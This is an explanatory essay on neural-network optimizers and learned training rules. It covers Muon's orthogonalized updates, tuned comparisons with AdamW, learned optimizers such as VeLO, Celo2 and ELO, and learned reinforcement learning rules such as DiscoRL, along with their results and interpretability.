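Any matrix M has a decomposition M = UΣVᵀ. U and V contain directions, and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each direction. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, an ordinary update mostly changes the network in those few directions. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which has the same directions but singular values of 1. Such a matrix is called orthogonal, or semi-orthogonal if it is not square.

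Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. The version in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) first divides M by its overall size to get X, then repeats two lines five times:

A = XXᵀ

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750AX + 2.0315A²X

Each round changes every singular value s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ and leaves the directions unchanged. Over five rounds, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71, while one that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.77. Neither settles at exactly 1, but the second is now only slightly larger than the first, instead of five times as large.

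The search that found Lion could not have found Muon, because Muon uses matrix multiplication and the search's list of functions did not include it. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their search space lacked the functions needed for more advanced optimizers. Zoph and Le's search likewise could not have found the transformer.

Several developers of large language models soon switched to Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Chinese models GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among those trained with it, and reports that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its loss. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for faster convergence and better stability, but keeps AdamW for some parts, including the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) refines the method by orthogonalizing each attention head separately.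 PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks, now includes Muon as a standard option.

*On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) reports that all of the most capable language models with a publicly disclosed optimizer used Muon, one of its variants or AdamW, with Muon and its variants heavily overrepresented. None used Lion. Companies that keep their methods secret may use something else, but on the public evidence, the optimizer that began to displace Adam was Muon, which people designed.

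### Controlled comparisons

Muon's adoption does not prove that it is much better. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites a finding that it doubles computational efficiency compared with AdamW, but earlier optimizers came with similar claims. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested how much of these claimed gains remains after careful tuning, comparing 11 optimizers, including Lion and Muon, on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time, repeating this until no change improved the results. For the largest, they extrapolated the best settings from those of the smaller models.

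They measured speedup as

speedup = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the new optimizer needs

Many earlier papers used a badly tuned AdamW as their baseline. Changing only the learning rate in one popular recipe made AdamW twice as fast, a gain as large as many new optimizers claimed. Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair, since the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

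The fastest optimizers, including Muon, all used matrix operations. They were up to about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. At that size Muon no longer improved scores on language tasks, averaging 67.0% against 67.2% for AdamW, and a fitted curve predicted that it would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes faster, but it fell further behind as models grew. The team did not test it above 520 million weights.

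*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, keeps more of Muon's advantage. It fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and each update, so that training mainly changes the matrix's direction. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon's speedup rose from about 10% to between 20% and 30%, and it grew with longer training. An 8-billion-weight model trained this way finished with a loss 0.04 lower than the AdamW version. The team chose the settings for both by hand, so this is weaker evidence than the tuned comparison.

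Counting tokens also ignores the time Muon's extra calculations take. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a test of small models on a single chip, Muon led on images when measured by training time, but AdamW led on language. The standard implementation of Muon took up more than half of the training time there. The slowdown is probably smaller for large developers, who can reduce it with better software. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an implementation that roughly halved the time per optimizer step for an 80-billion-weight model.

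### What people later understood about Lion

Chen and colleagues could explain Lion's success only in general terms. They suggested that taking the sign adds noise, which helps a model do well on new data. Later work showed more precisely what problem the formula solves.

The key is weight decay. Rearranging Lion's update gives

θₜ = (1 − αλ)θₜ₋₁ − α · sign(cₜ)

If the old weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ, the first term has a size of at most (1 − αλ)/λ = 1/λ − α, and the second adds at most α, so the new weight lies within the same limits. With λ = 1, for example, a weight that starts between −1 and 1 always stays in that range. Lion therefore minimizes the loss under a constraint that nobody had written into the search.

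*Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion approaches a point θ* that satisfies the standard conditions for a solution to this constrained problem:

|θ*ᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight i, and λ⟨θ*, ∇f(θ*)⟩ + ‖∇f(θ*)‖₁ = 0

Here f is the loss, ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up absolute values. In plain terms, each weight is either at a point where a slight change would not affect the loss, or at its limit, where only going beyond the limit would reduce the loss.

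The theory of Lion also helped explain Muon, an optimizer designed by people. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) builds on an earlier analysis of Lion and places both optimizers in one family, called Lion-𝒦. Lion sets every entry of its update to +1 or −1 and limits the size of each weight, while Muon sets every singular value of its update to about 1 and limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix. In an idealized version with infinitely small steps, the loss can rise temporarily for any optimizer in the family, but a quantity that combines the loss with the momentum keeps falling.

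This is more than experts knew about Adam when they adopted it, but they still understand Lion only partly. The theory describes where Lion ends up, but it doesn't explain why limiting the weights in this way should produce a better image model or why the benefit should fade on large language datasets.

Muon has similar gaps. If it works because its updates are orthogonal, more exact orthogonalization should help, but Huang (2026), in *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?*, found that rough and exact versions reached nearly the same loss. Do and colleagues proved that Muon can fail even to find the mean of a set of numbers. With a single weight, orthogonalizing an update leaves little more than its sign, so Muon settles where upward and downward steps balance, which for skewed data is generally not the mean. The error shrinks as batches get larger, so it may matter little in large training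 runs.

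## VeLO and Celo2, optimizers that are themselves neural networks

The search that produced Lion returned a formula that people could simplify and study. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network. Meta-training sets this network's weights by running it on many training tasks and adjusting the weights so that the models it trains do better. This leaves more of the design to computation than a search over formulas does.

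### From gradient history to weight updates

Researchers were training simple update rules as early as the 1990s. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) credit Andrychowicz and colleagues (2016) with reviving the idea. Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained a recurrent network to act as the optimizer for deep learning tasks in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*.

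Later optimizers mostly build on a simpler design, which Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe in detail. One training step goes as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient for every weight, as usual.
2. Update several running averages. Three of them average the gradient, with factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, so they cover roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. A fourth averages the squared gradient, as in Adam. Others average the squared gradient over each row and column of a weight matrix.
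3. Turn these into 39 features for each weight. They include the weight's current value, several versions of the gradient divided by its usual size, and 11 numbers that encode how many steps have passed.
4. Feed the features into a network with two hidden layers of four units each. It outputs a direction d and a magnitude m.
5. Change the weight: θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − λ₁ · d · exp(λ₂ · m), where λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.001.

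The same tiny network handles every weight in the model, one at a time, so it needs fewer than 200 weights of its own and can train a model of any size. Its input features encode a lot of human knowledge. One is the average gradient divided by its usual size, which is essentially Adam's update, so a network that output this feature unchanged would behave much like Adam.

Meta-training adjusts the small network's weights, φ, to make this quantity as low as possible:

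J(φ) = average over tasks of (1/T) · Σₜ L(θₜ)

Here L(θₜ) is the loss of the model in training after t steps, and T is the length of the run. In principle, backpropagation could calculate how J depends on φ, but over thousands of steps the resulting gradients become very noisy. Most recent work uses evolution strategies instead. The program adds random noise εᵢ to φ, trains a model with the altered optimizer, records the loss, and repeats this n times. It then estimates the gradient as

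∇J ≈ (1 / nσ²) · Σᵢ J(φ + εᵢ) · εᵢ

where σ is the size of the noise. Changes that led to a high loss get a large weight in the sum, so moving φ the opposite way should lower the loss. Like the rule that trained Zoph and Le's controller, this needs only scores.

### VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months

Google introduced VeLO, short for "versatile learned optimizer", in November 2022, applying this approach on a much larger scale. For each weight matrix, VeLO adds a larger recurrent network that takes in summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed, and outputs the weights for the tiny network that updates that matrix. VeLO can therefore use a different rule for every layer and change the rules as training goes on. It also sets its own step sizes, so there is no learning rate to tune.

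Metz and colleagues generated meta-training tasks at random from many families of small networks, including image classifiers, transformers and other learned optimizers. Meta-training ran on 1,000 to 4,000 TPU chips for about four weeks and used about 4,000 TPU-months. Moudgil and colleagues estimated that this was roughly ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

In its first tests, on 83 small tasks, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. It was more than four times as fast on about half of the tasks and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. A single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a relative of Adam, tried on each task in over 85% of cases. These tasks resembled the ones in meta-training, but VeLO also matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks.

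VeLO did worse the further a task was from its meta-training. Metz and colleagues report that it fell behind at around 500 million weights (Moudgil and colleagues put the limit at 600 million). It trailed tuned Adam on an image model of 650 million weights. On a language model of 8 billion weights, it was unstable and lost to an untuned Adafactor baseline. Few meta-training tasks had involved models even 5% as large as the 500-million limit. VeLO also got worse in runs of more than about 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned only to stand still instead of walking.

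Even a language model of 100 million weights often diverged until the team added weight decay, which gave users a setting to tune again. Metz and colleagues still concluded that, with enough computation, learned update rules can beat hand-designed ones. They estimated that this takes about 100 million times as much computation as most supervised learning.

### An independent test of VeLO

A year later, in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and Samsung tested whether VeLO was worth the compute used to train it. They compared it with five human-designed optimizers, all at their default settings, on four MLCommons tasks: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing medical scans, classifying ImageNet photographs and predicting properties of molecules.

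VeLO does have one important setting, the number of training steps, which the user must specify in advance. It bases its step sizes on that number. When Rezk and colleagues gave VeLO the number of steps that would fit into the time limit, it reached the target training loss on the molecule task but not on the advertising task. When they gave it 75% of that number, the results were reversed.

After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the molecule task, where it also had the highest loss on new data. Yet in Google's test, the molecule task was the one on which VeLO lost to tuned Adam. These conflicting results suggest that comparisons between optimizers depend heavily on the set-up.

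The benchmark gives a speed score of 1 to an optimizer that always reaches the target first. On training loss, measured by time, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. On validation data, which the model does not train on, VeLO had the best score, 0.71, ahead of NAdamW with 0.49. Rezk and colleagues suspect that this advantage was partly accidental. Several of the models were overfitting, so less training helped them, and VeLO completed fewer steps in the same time because each of its steps is slower.

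Four tasks are a small sample. But default settings are a weak baseline, and an optimizer that used 4,000 TPU-months of meta-training should beat them easily on new tasks, because only savings on new tasks can make up for that computation.

### Celo2's algorithm

Celo2, which Moudgil and colleagues published in February 2026, hands much less over to learning. For each weight matrix p, one step goes as follows:

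1. Update the running averages and build the features for every weight, scaling each feature to a typical size of 1. Celo2 leaves out the features that encode the step number.
2. Feed the features into the learned network, which has two hidden layers of eight units. It outputs one number per weight, and together these numbers form a proposed update, Δ, with the same shape as p.
3. Orthogonalize Δ with Newton–Schulz iteration, the procedure used in Muon.
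4. Normalize: Δ ← Δ / ‖Δ‖, where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the average squared entry.
5. Change the weights: p ← p − ηΔ − ηαp, where η is the learning rate and α sets the weight decay.

The fourth line rescales the network's output Δ so that its typical entry is 1, whether it was 0.003 or 30 before. The typical change to a weight is then η, so the network determines only the direction of the update, and the user sets its size. People also supply the schedule that raises the learning rate at the start of training and lowers it later. In the language model tests, AdamW handled the embeddings (the layers that turn tokens into numbers) and the weights that aren't part of matrices.

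Celo2 deliberately does not learn the step size. An earlier version, Celo, learned the step-size schedule too, and Moudgil and colleagues blame this for its failure on large models. A suitable step size depends on model size and run length, while a good update direction seems to depend on them much less.

Meta-training Celo2 took 4.5 hours on one GPU. The tasks were to train very small networks, for 100 to 2,000 steps, to classify images from four standard datasets, shrunk to 8×8 pixels. Two techniques made this possible. One was a variant of evolution strategies that updates φ after every 50 steps of a run, whereas VeLO needed complete runs. The other was to multiply the starting weights of each small network by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so that meta-training included gradients of very different sizes.

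VeLO used 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours. That is roughly 650,000 times as many chip-hours as Celo2 used, although the two used different types of chips.

### Results on language models

Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo2 on language models of 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion weights. The largest task was about a million times the size of those in meta-training. Celo2 remained stable and finished ahead of AdamW and VeLO at all three sizes. The AdamW baseline was well tuned. Its settings came from earlier work with a larger tuning budget, and the team then tuned its weight decay further. On an ImageNet model, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, in a run 25 times longer than any in its meta-training. On three Atari games, it roughly matched tuned AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at much lower scores.

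Muon was harder to beat. In a comparison at 124 million weights, Muon finished with a loss of 3.35636 and the default version of Celo2 with a slightly worse 3.36785. Celo2 moved ahead only after the team borrowed another detail from the version of Muon they were testing, which multiplies the normalized update by 0.2. Its loss was then 3.35588, about 0.0005 lower than Muon's. That difference is negligible, so the two optimizers tied at this size.

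Celo2 also needs more memory than Adam, since it keeps more running averages, and orthogonalization makes it about 1.3 times as slow.

### How much of Celo2's success comes from learning

The comparison with Muon isolates the effect of Celo2's learned network. Muon orthogonalizes a running average of the gradient, while Celo2 orthogonalizes the network's output. The two optimizers were otherwise identical, including the normalization, the factor of 0.2 and the use of Adam for the remaining weights. Replacing the one-line average with a meta-trained network lowered the loss for most of the run, but by the end it had gained almost nothing.

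Moudgil and colleagues also varied the recipe on the 30-million-weight model, using Celo2-base, a version that omits orthogonalization and has the learned network update every weight.

| Version of Celo2-base | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 3.812 |
| Hidden layers of 4 units instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| Hidden layers of 16 units | 3.857 |
| Hidden layers of 32 units | 3.869 |
| Network outputs a magnitude as well as a direction | 3.900 |
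| Update not normalized | 3.961 |
| No random rescaling of starting weights in meta-training | 4.417 |

Normalization and random rescaling were human ideas, and removing either clearly hurt performance. Giving the network more to learn made it slightly worse, whether by adding units beyond eight or by having it also output a magnitude. The bitter lesson would suggest the opposite, although four tiny image tasks may be too few for a bigger network to help.

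The learned part still contributes something. Celo2-base trained the 124-million-weight model stably without Muon or Adam. Adding orthogonalization after meta-training improved the results, and including it during meta-training improved them further, so the network must have adapted to it.

My reading of "VeLO against Celo2" would be too simple if it treated the pair as a contest between computation and human knowledge.

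Nobody has yet meta-trained Celo2's design with anything close to the compute used for VeLO, and Moudgil and colleagues left even modest extensions, such as meta-training on language models, to future work. Their results show that well-chosen human structure can replace an enormous amount of computation, but not how well the same design would perform with more compute.

### ELO and imitation of human-designed optimizers

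In July 2026, *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with Celo2, introduced ELO, a method that improves meta-training without changing the optimizer's design. Ordinary meta-training wastes computation because every run starts from random weights. The optimizer therefore gets most of its practice on the early steps, which it soon handles well, and little on the late ones, where it tends to fail.

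ELO saves the state of each run at the point where the loss was lowest, just before progress stalled or reversed. With a probability of 80%, the next run resumes from a saved state. On its own this made meta-training unstable, because an untrained optimizer can't cope with the hard late steps. So ELO first has the network imitate a human-designed "expert" optimizer. The imitation loss compares the network's update, Δ, with the expert's, Δᴱ:

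imitation loss = 0.7 · (1 − cos(Δ, Δᴱ)) + 0.3 · | ‖Δ‖ − ‖Δᴱ‖ |

The first term measures the difference in direction and the second the difference in length. The full meta-training loss is

(1 − a) · imitation loss + a · task loss

where a rises from 0 to 1 over the course of meta-training. By the end, only the task matters, and the network is free to depart from the expert. For Celo2's network, the best expert was Muon. The whole process took less than seven hours on one H100 GPU.

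The resulting optimizer, ELO-Celo2, reached a lower loss than both tuned AdamW and tuned Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million weights. Beating Muon, which had served as its teacher, is better evidence for learning than the earlier tie. On ImageNet, a vision transformer averaged 76.4% accuracy over three runs with ELO-Celo2, compared with 74.0% with AdamW. Each optimizer used the amount of image alteration that suited it best. The gain on an older type of image network was only 0.3 points.

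At 1.3 billion weights, however, Muon had the lowest loss again. ELO-Celo2 still beat AdamW, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong human-designed ones. They suspect that larger-scale meta-training is crucial for fixing this, but they lacked the computing power to try it. Learned optimizers have improved a lot since VeLO, which broke down at around 500 million weights, but they still fall behind the best human-designed ones as models grow. No developer of a leading language model has disclosed using one.

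### What people can read in a learned optimizer

The most thorough attempt to look inside such networks used much smaller ones. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) meta-trained a separate recurrent network for each of four simple tasks, the largest of which was training a digit classifier with 82,250 weights. All four networks beat momentum, RMSProp and Adam, even though the team had tried 2,500 settings for each of these.

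Their main tool was a graph of the update against the gradient, with the network's internal state held fixed. For gradient descent, this graph is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. A line that flattens at both ends indicates gradient clipping, which limits the effect of extreme gradients. A line that moves up or down as the state changes indicates momentum, and a change in slope indicates a change in the learning rate. The learned optimizers did all of these things, so they had rediscovered much of what people already used. They also lowered the learning rate after large gradients, as some human-designed optimizers do, but by a new mechanism. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could identify these techniques but wrote that they "still lack a holistic picture" of how the pieces fit together.

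Another approach is symbolic distillation. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, recorded the inputs and outputs of a learned optimizer and then searched for short formulas that fit them. One result was

Δx = 0.013 · exp(−0.835 · asinh(t)) · (erfc(sinh(gₜ) + Σᵢ cᵢ · tanh(gₜ₋ᵢ)) − 1)

where the sum runs over the latest 20 gradients. It looks forbidding, but an expert can take it apart. The first factor is a step size that shrinks over time, roughly in proportion to t^−0.835. The sum is a form of momentum in which tanh limits the influence of any single gradient. The function erfc(z) − 1 falls smoothly from 1 to −1 as z rises, so it points the update downhill and caps its size. This optimizer took only gradients as input. Distillation becomes much harder with dozens of inputs, as Goldie and colleagues found with other learned rules.

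Researchers have mainly described how VeLO behaves. Metz and colleagues observed that it raises its step sizes quickly at the start and then lowers them gradually, a schedule nobody had programmed. Step sizes could differ by a factor of up to a million between groups of weights in the same model. The loss often drops sharply just before the end of training, which VeLO is told in advance. Users can learn from these observations what to expect, but not how VeLO arrives at a particular update or which new task will make it fail.

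A more readable output is possible. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, published in October, use a network of about 37,000 weights that only chooses how much each stretch of past gradients should count:

Δθ = −Σₕ αₕ · Sₕ

Here Sₕ is the average gradient over one stretch of past steps and αₕ is the coefficient the network assigns to it. Anyone can inspect the coefficients at any step, but not why the network produces them. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours, and the optimizer reached a lower loss than Adam on two tiny language models (3.463 against 3.810 on the first, 4.250 against 4.268 on the second), although Adam still updated the embedding and output layers. All the baselines ran at their default settings, so these results can't show that the method beats a tuned baseline. When the network updated all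 the weights of the second model, each step took 2.3 times as long as with Adam.

An expert can follow Celo2's features, orthogonalization, normalization and final update line by line, and only the small network in the middle is opaque. Because normalization comes after the network, a strange output cannot produce an enormous step, though the step may still fail to lower the loss. Moudgil and colleagues tested which parts of the recipe matter but did not work out what rule the network had learned.

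## DiscoRL, a learned reinforcement learning rule

Learned optimizers still perform worse than Muon on larger language models. In reinforcement learning, however, DiscoRL, a rule stored in the weights of a neural network, has beaten the best human-designed rules on a major benchmark. It is the clearest case so far of a winning training rule that is not a formula. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published it in *Nature*.

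In reinforcement learning, an agent (here a neural network that plays a game) receives an observation, chooses an action and sometimes gets a reward. Its policy gives a probability for each possible action. Training should make the actions that lead to more reward likelier, but a reward may arrive hundreds of steps after the action that earned it. Most human-designed rules therefore also train a value function, which predicts future reward. They usually do this by bootstrapping, which means that the target for one prediction depends on the next prediction:

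target for V(sₜ) = rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁)

Here V(sₜ) is the predicted future reward in situation sₜ, rₜ is the reward the agent has just received, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes distant rewards count for less. People invented both the value function and bootstrapping, but the DeepMind team wanted to leave such choices to a search.

### LPG, the ancestor of DiscoRL

Several of the same researchers had tried this five years earlier. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built an agent that output a policy and a list of 30 numbers, y, with no preset meaning. A second network, called LPG (for "Learned Policy Gradient"), took in the rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions and the values of y. For each time step it returned a number π̂, which says how strongly to encourage the chosen action, and a target ŷ for the list.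 The agent's weights θ then changed as follows:

Δθ ∝ average of [ π̂ · ∇ log π(a|s) − α · ∇ D(y, ŷ) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, D measures the distance between the agent's list and its target, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term has the same form as the rule that trained Zoph and Le's controller, except that a network supplies π̂ in place of the reward minus a baseline. At first the targets for y are arbitrary and don't affect how the agent plays. They become useful only if meta-training finds both something worth predicting and a way to use the prediction.

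LPG doesn't receive the game's images or the identity of the chosen action, so it can train agents for very different games. It was meta-trained only on toy problems, such as small grids with objects to collect, and it beat A2C, a standard human-designed rule, on most of them. LPG also trained agents that outperformed humans on 14 Atari games, which are far more complex than the toy problems, but it performed worse than A2C across Atari as a whole.

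To find out what y had come to represent, Oh and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the true value function from it. The network's estimates were almost as accurate as those of a standard method for learning values. It also worked for lower discount factors, for which the standard method's single number holds too little information. So the search had largely produced a value function, in a form that holds more information than the standard one.

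### How DiscoRL learns from many agents

DiscoRL keeps LPG's basic idea but replaces the toy problems with full video games. Its meta-network, the network that serves as the training rule, starts with random weights and so begins as a random rule. Meta-training repeats this cycle:

1. Many agents play, each in its own game. Each agent outputs a policy π and two sets of predictions with no preset meaning: y, which depends on the situation, and z, which also depends on a possible action. It also predicts the value of each action and makes an auxiliary prediction about the policy, and people defined what these two mean.
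2. The meta-network processes a short stretch of play from the end to the beginning, including the agent's outputs and rewards. It returns the targets π̂, ŷ and ẑ.
3. Each agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets, which lowers the loss D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_aux. The last term covers the predictions that people defined.
4. After several such updates, the program measures how much reward the agents now get and adjusts the meta-network's weights, η, to increase it.

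The fourth step uses a meta-gradient, which follows from the chain rule:

∇J(η) ≈ average over agents of (∂θ/∂η) · (∂J/∂θ)

J is the reward. The first factor measures how a small change in the rule would have affected an agent's weights, and the second measures how a small change in those weights would affect the agent's reward. Unlike the evolution strategies behind VeLO, this method requires backpropagation through a series of agent updates, which takes a lot of memory and engineering.

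The search therefore had a lot of freedom in what to predict and how to use those predictions, but people still supplied much of the structure. The online notes for *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* list the agent's architecture, the auxiliary predictions, the distance measure and the meta-training procedure among the human-designed parts. The goal was also fixed. DiscoRL can find better ways to pursue a reward, but people have to specify it.

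### Results on games

The team meta-trained the first version, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark and then used the finished rule to train new agents on them from scratch. According to the paper notes, it reached an interquartile mean of 13.86. Scores on this benchmark normally use the scale

(agent's score − random play) / (human score − random play)

so 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a human player. If random play earned 100 points and a human 1,100, an agent would need 13,960 points for a score of 13.86. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few games with enormous scores can't dominate it.

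That result beat every earlier published rule designed by people. Training also took less time than with MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. But the search had optimized Disco57 for these same 57 games, which gave it an advantage over general-purpose rules designed by people.

The tests on other games are better evidence. Without further meta-training, Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. On NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, it would have taken third place in a 2021 competition without the hand-made subtasks that people often add. Oh and colleagues also report that DiscoRL works for agents with many more weights and much more training data than those in its meta-training, a kind of transfer that learned optimizers have struggled with.

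A second version, Disco103, added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks, to the meta-training. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on the puzzle game Sokoban. Neither game was part of its meta-training, so the gains there didn't come just from training on the test games. But the team increased the variety of games, the number of agents and the computation together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

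Disco57 used 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours, and Disco103 used 2,048 cores for 60 hours. Disco103's total, about 123,000 core-hours, is large for an academic group but only a few percent of what VeLO used, although the chips differ. The best Atari rule emerged after about 600 million steps per game, roughly the length of three ordinary training runs.

DiscoRL fits the bitter lesson better than the learned optimizers do. LPG, which was trained on toy problems, did worse than a standard human-designed rule. DiscoRL was trained with more computation on harder games, and it beat the best human-designed rules. But people made all 103 games, and more computation can't by itself supply more of them.

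### Randomly generated games and independent tests

One possible answer is to generate the games automatically. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), an independent project from November, used random neural networks as games. One network determines how the agent's action changes a list of 32 numbers, and two others determine the reward. Gaspard kept only games in which DQN, a standard human-designed rule, could learn to beat simple patterns of actions, and chose 16 of these. Gaspard then trained a new DiscoRL-type rule on the 16 games, starting from random weights, for 224.8 million steps, about 150 times fewer than Disco57 needed.

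The trained rule did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, including six designed by people, so training on random games can improve a rule's performance on human-designed ones. But DQN beat it on all six human-designed games and on all but one of the generated games. The result comes from a single meta-training run with little computation, so it doesn't show whether the method would catch up with more.

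Gaspard also ran the released version of Disco103 on the six human-designed games. It beat DQN on Qbert and Seaquest and lost on the other four. On Breakout it averaged 1.6 points, against 9.2 for DQN. These tests differed greatly from the original ones, since the agents were small, trained for only 4 million steps and received the console's memory contents instead of images. The results suggest that DiscoRL's advantage depends on the setting.

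Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found similarly mixed results on small test problems. In one, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, and the effects of its actions reverse partway through training. Disco103 seemed to adapt much better than DQN, but DQN was training on a larger store of old experience, most of which had become misleading. When Luo gave both rules equally large stores, DQN did slightly better.

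### What researchers know about the rule

Oh and colleagues analysed the predictions that had no preset meaning. These often spike shortly before an important event, such as a large reward. They also contain information about the future entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the agent will spread its probabilities over the available actions. They depend on different parts of the image than the policy and the value function do. When the team altered later predictions, the targets for earlier ones changed strongly, so the rule had developed its own form of bootstrapping.

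This shows what information the predictions carry and that the rule uses it, but not how the meta-network calculates a particular target, why that target helps the agent learn, or which games the rule will fail on. Like other rules stored in trained weights, DiscoRL is not human-readable. Humans don't understand it either, though they know more about how it works than they did at first.

Disco103 has an internal memory that normally carries over from one update to the next. Luo also tested the rule with this memory reset to zero after every update. The intact rule could solve the paddle game when all rewards were multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 1,000, but with the resets it failed whenever the multiplier was below 1.

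Luo then transplanted memories between training runs. An agent with tiny rewards scored 0.90 (out of about 1) when it started with the memory from a run with equally tiny rewards. It scored 0.53 with the memory from a run whose rewards were a million times larger, and only 0.02 when Luo restored that memory after each update. The memory evidently holds something related to the size of the rewards, and the rule needs to be able to revise it. Knowledge like this lets people predict failures, but this finding may not apply widely. In a simplified version of Breakout, the rule worked at every reward size tested, even without its memory.

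### From a learned network to a formula

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) instead limited what the network could learn so that people could later write what it learned as a formula.

The starting point was PPO, a popular human-designed rule. For each action, PPO uses the ratio r, which is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the advantage A, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average. Training should raise r when A is positive and lower it when A is negative, but large changes are risky. PPO therefore stops encouraging a good action once r exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is a small number, and stops discouraging a bad one once r falls below 1 − ε.

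Lu and colleagues replaced this cut-off with a small network that outputs a penalty, f(r, A), and meta-trained it with evolution strategies. They designed the network to always meet the conditions of an existing theory, which guarantees that each update improves the policy in an idealized setting. They also started it close to PPO. Meta-training took two days on four GPUs and used a single task, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk. The learned rule also beat PPO on most of the other simulated robots.

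A version that started from scratch did much worse, even though its meta-training ran for two days on 350 TPU chips. Starting with human knowledge helped more here than a large increase in computation.

Because the penalty depends on only two numbers, the team could plot it and look for patterns. They found two that mattered and wrote them as a formula:

f(r, A) = ReLU((r − 1)A − 2 · tanh((r − 1)A / 2)) if A ≥ 0

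f(r, A) = ReLU(log(r)A − 0.6 · tanh(log(r)A / 0.6)) if A < 0

The slope of the whole objective, rA − f, shows how strongly training pushes r up or down. For a good action with A = 1, the slope is 0.94 at r = 1.5 and 0.18 at r = 4, so the push fades gradually, while PPO's stops abruptly. For a bad action with A = −1, the slope is −0.97 at r = 0.9 but +0.34 at r = 0.5. Once the action's probability has fallen to about 56% of its old value, the formula starts to push it back up. This keeps the agent from giving up too early on actions that look bad, so it continues to explore more than it would with PPO.

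In tests on simulated robots, the formula performed as well as the network and better than PPO, even though all three used settings people had chosen for PPO. The network had also learned sharp spikes around r = 1, but adding them to the formula didn't help, so they were probably accidental. People can read this rule and have at least a plausible explanation of why it works.

### Networks, formulas and language model proposals

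The same approach would be very hard to apply to DiscoRL. Goldie and colleagues didn't attempt it even on LPG, DiscoRL's much simpler ancestor, because they considered it computationally infeasible. LPG has 19 inputs and depends on a series of past steps, so they estimated that distilling it would take a formula with more than 380 variables.

For simpler rules, they compared four ways of producing a design. They rated interpretability by their own judgement:

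| Method | Extra training runs needed | Interpretability | Scales to complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-train a neural network | Many | Bad | Best |
| Distil it into another network | None | Bad | Good |
| Distil it into a formula | None | Medium | Bad |
| Ask a language model for code | Few | Good | Medium |

Distilled formulas rated only "medium" because they tend to be full of unexplained constants, whereas the language model's proposals came with explanations in words. For the PPO penalty, the language model's formulas did worse than the networks on the training tasks but best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. For OPEN, the optimizer with a dozen inputs, the language model failed badly in one version of the test, and in another its best proposal was nearly the same as Adam. The language model could not be used on LPG because no human algorithm uses predictions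 without a preset meaning, so it had nothing to start from.

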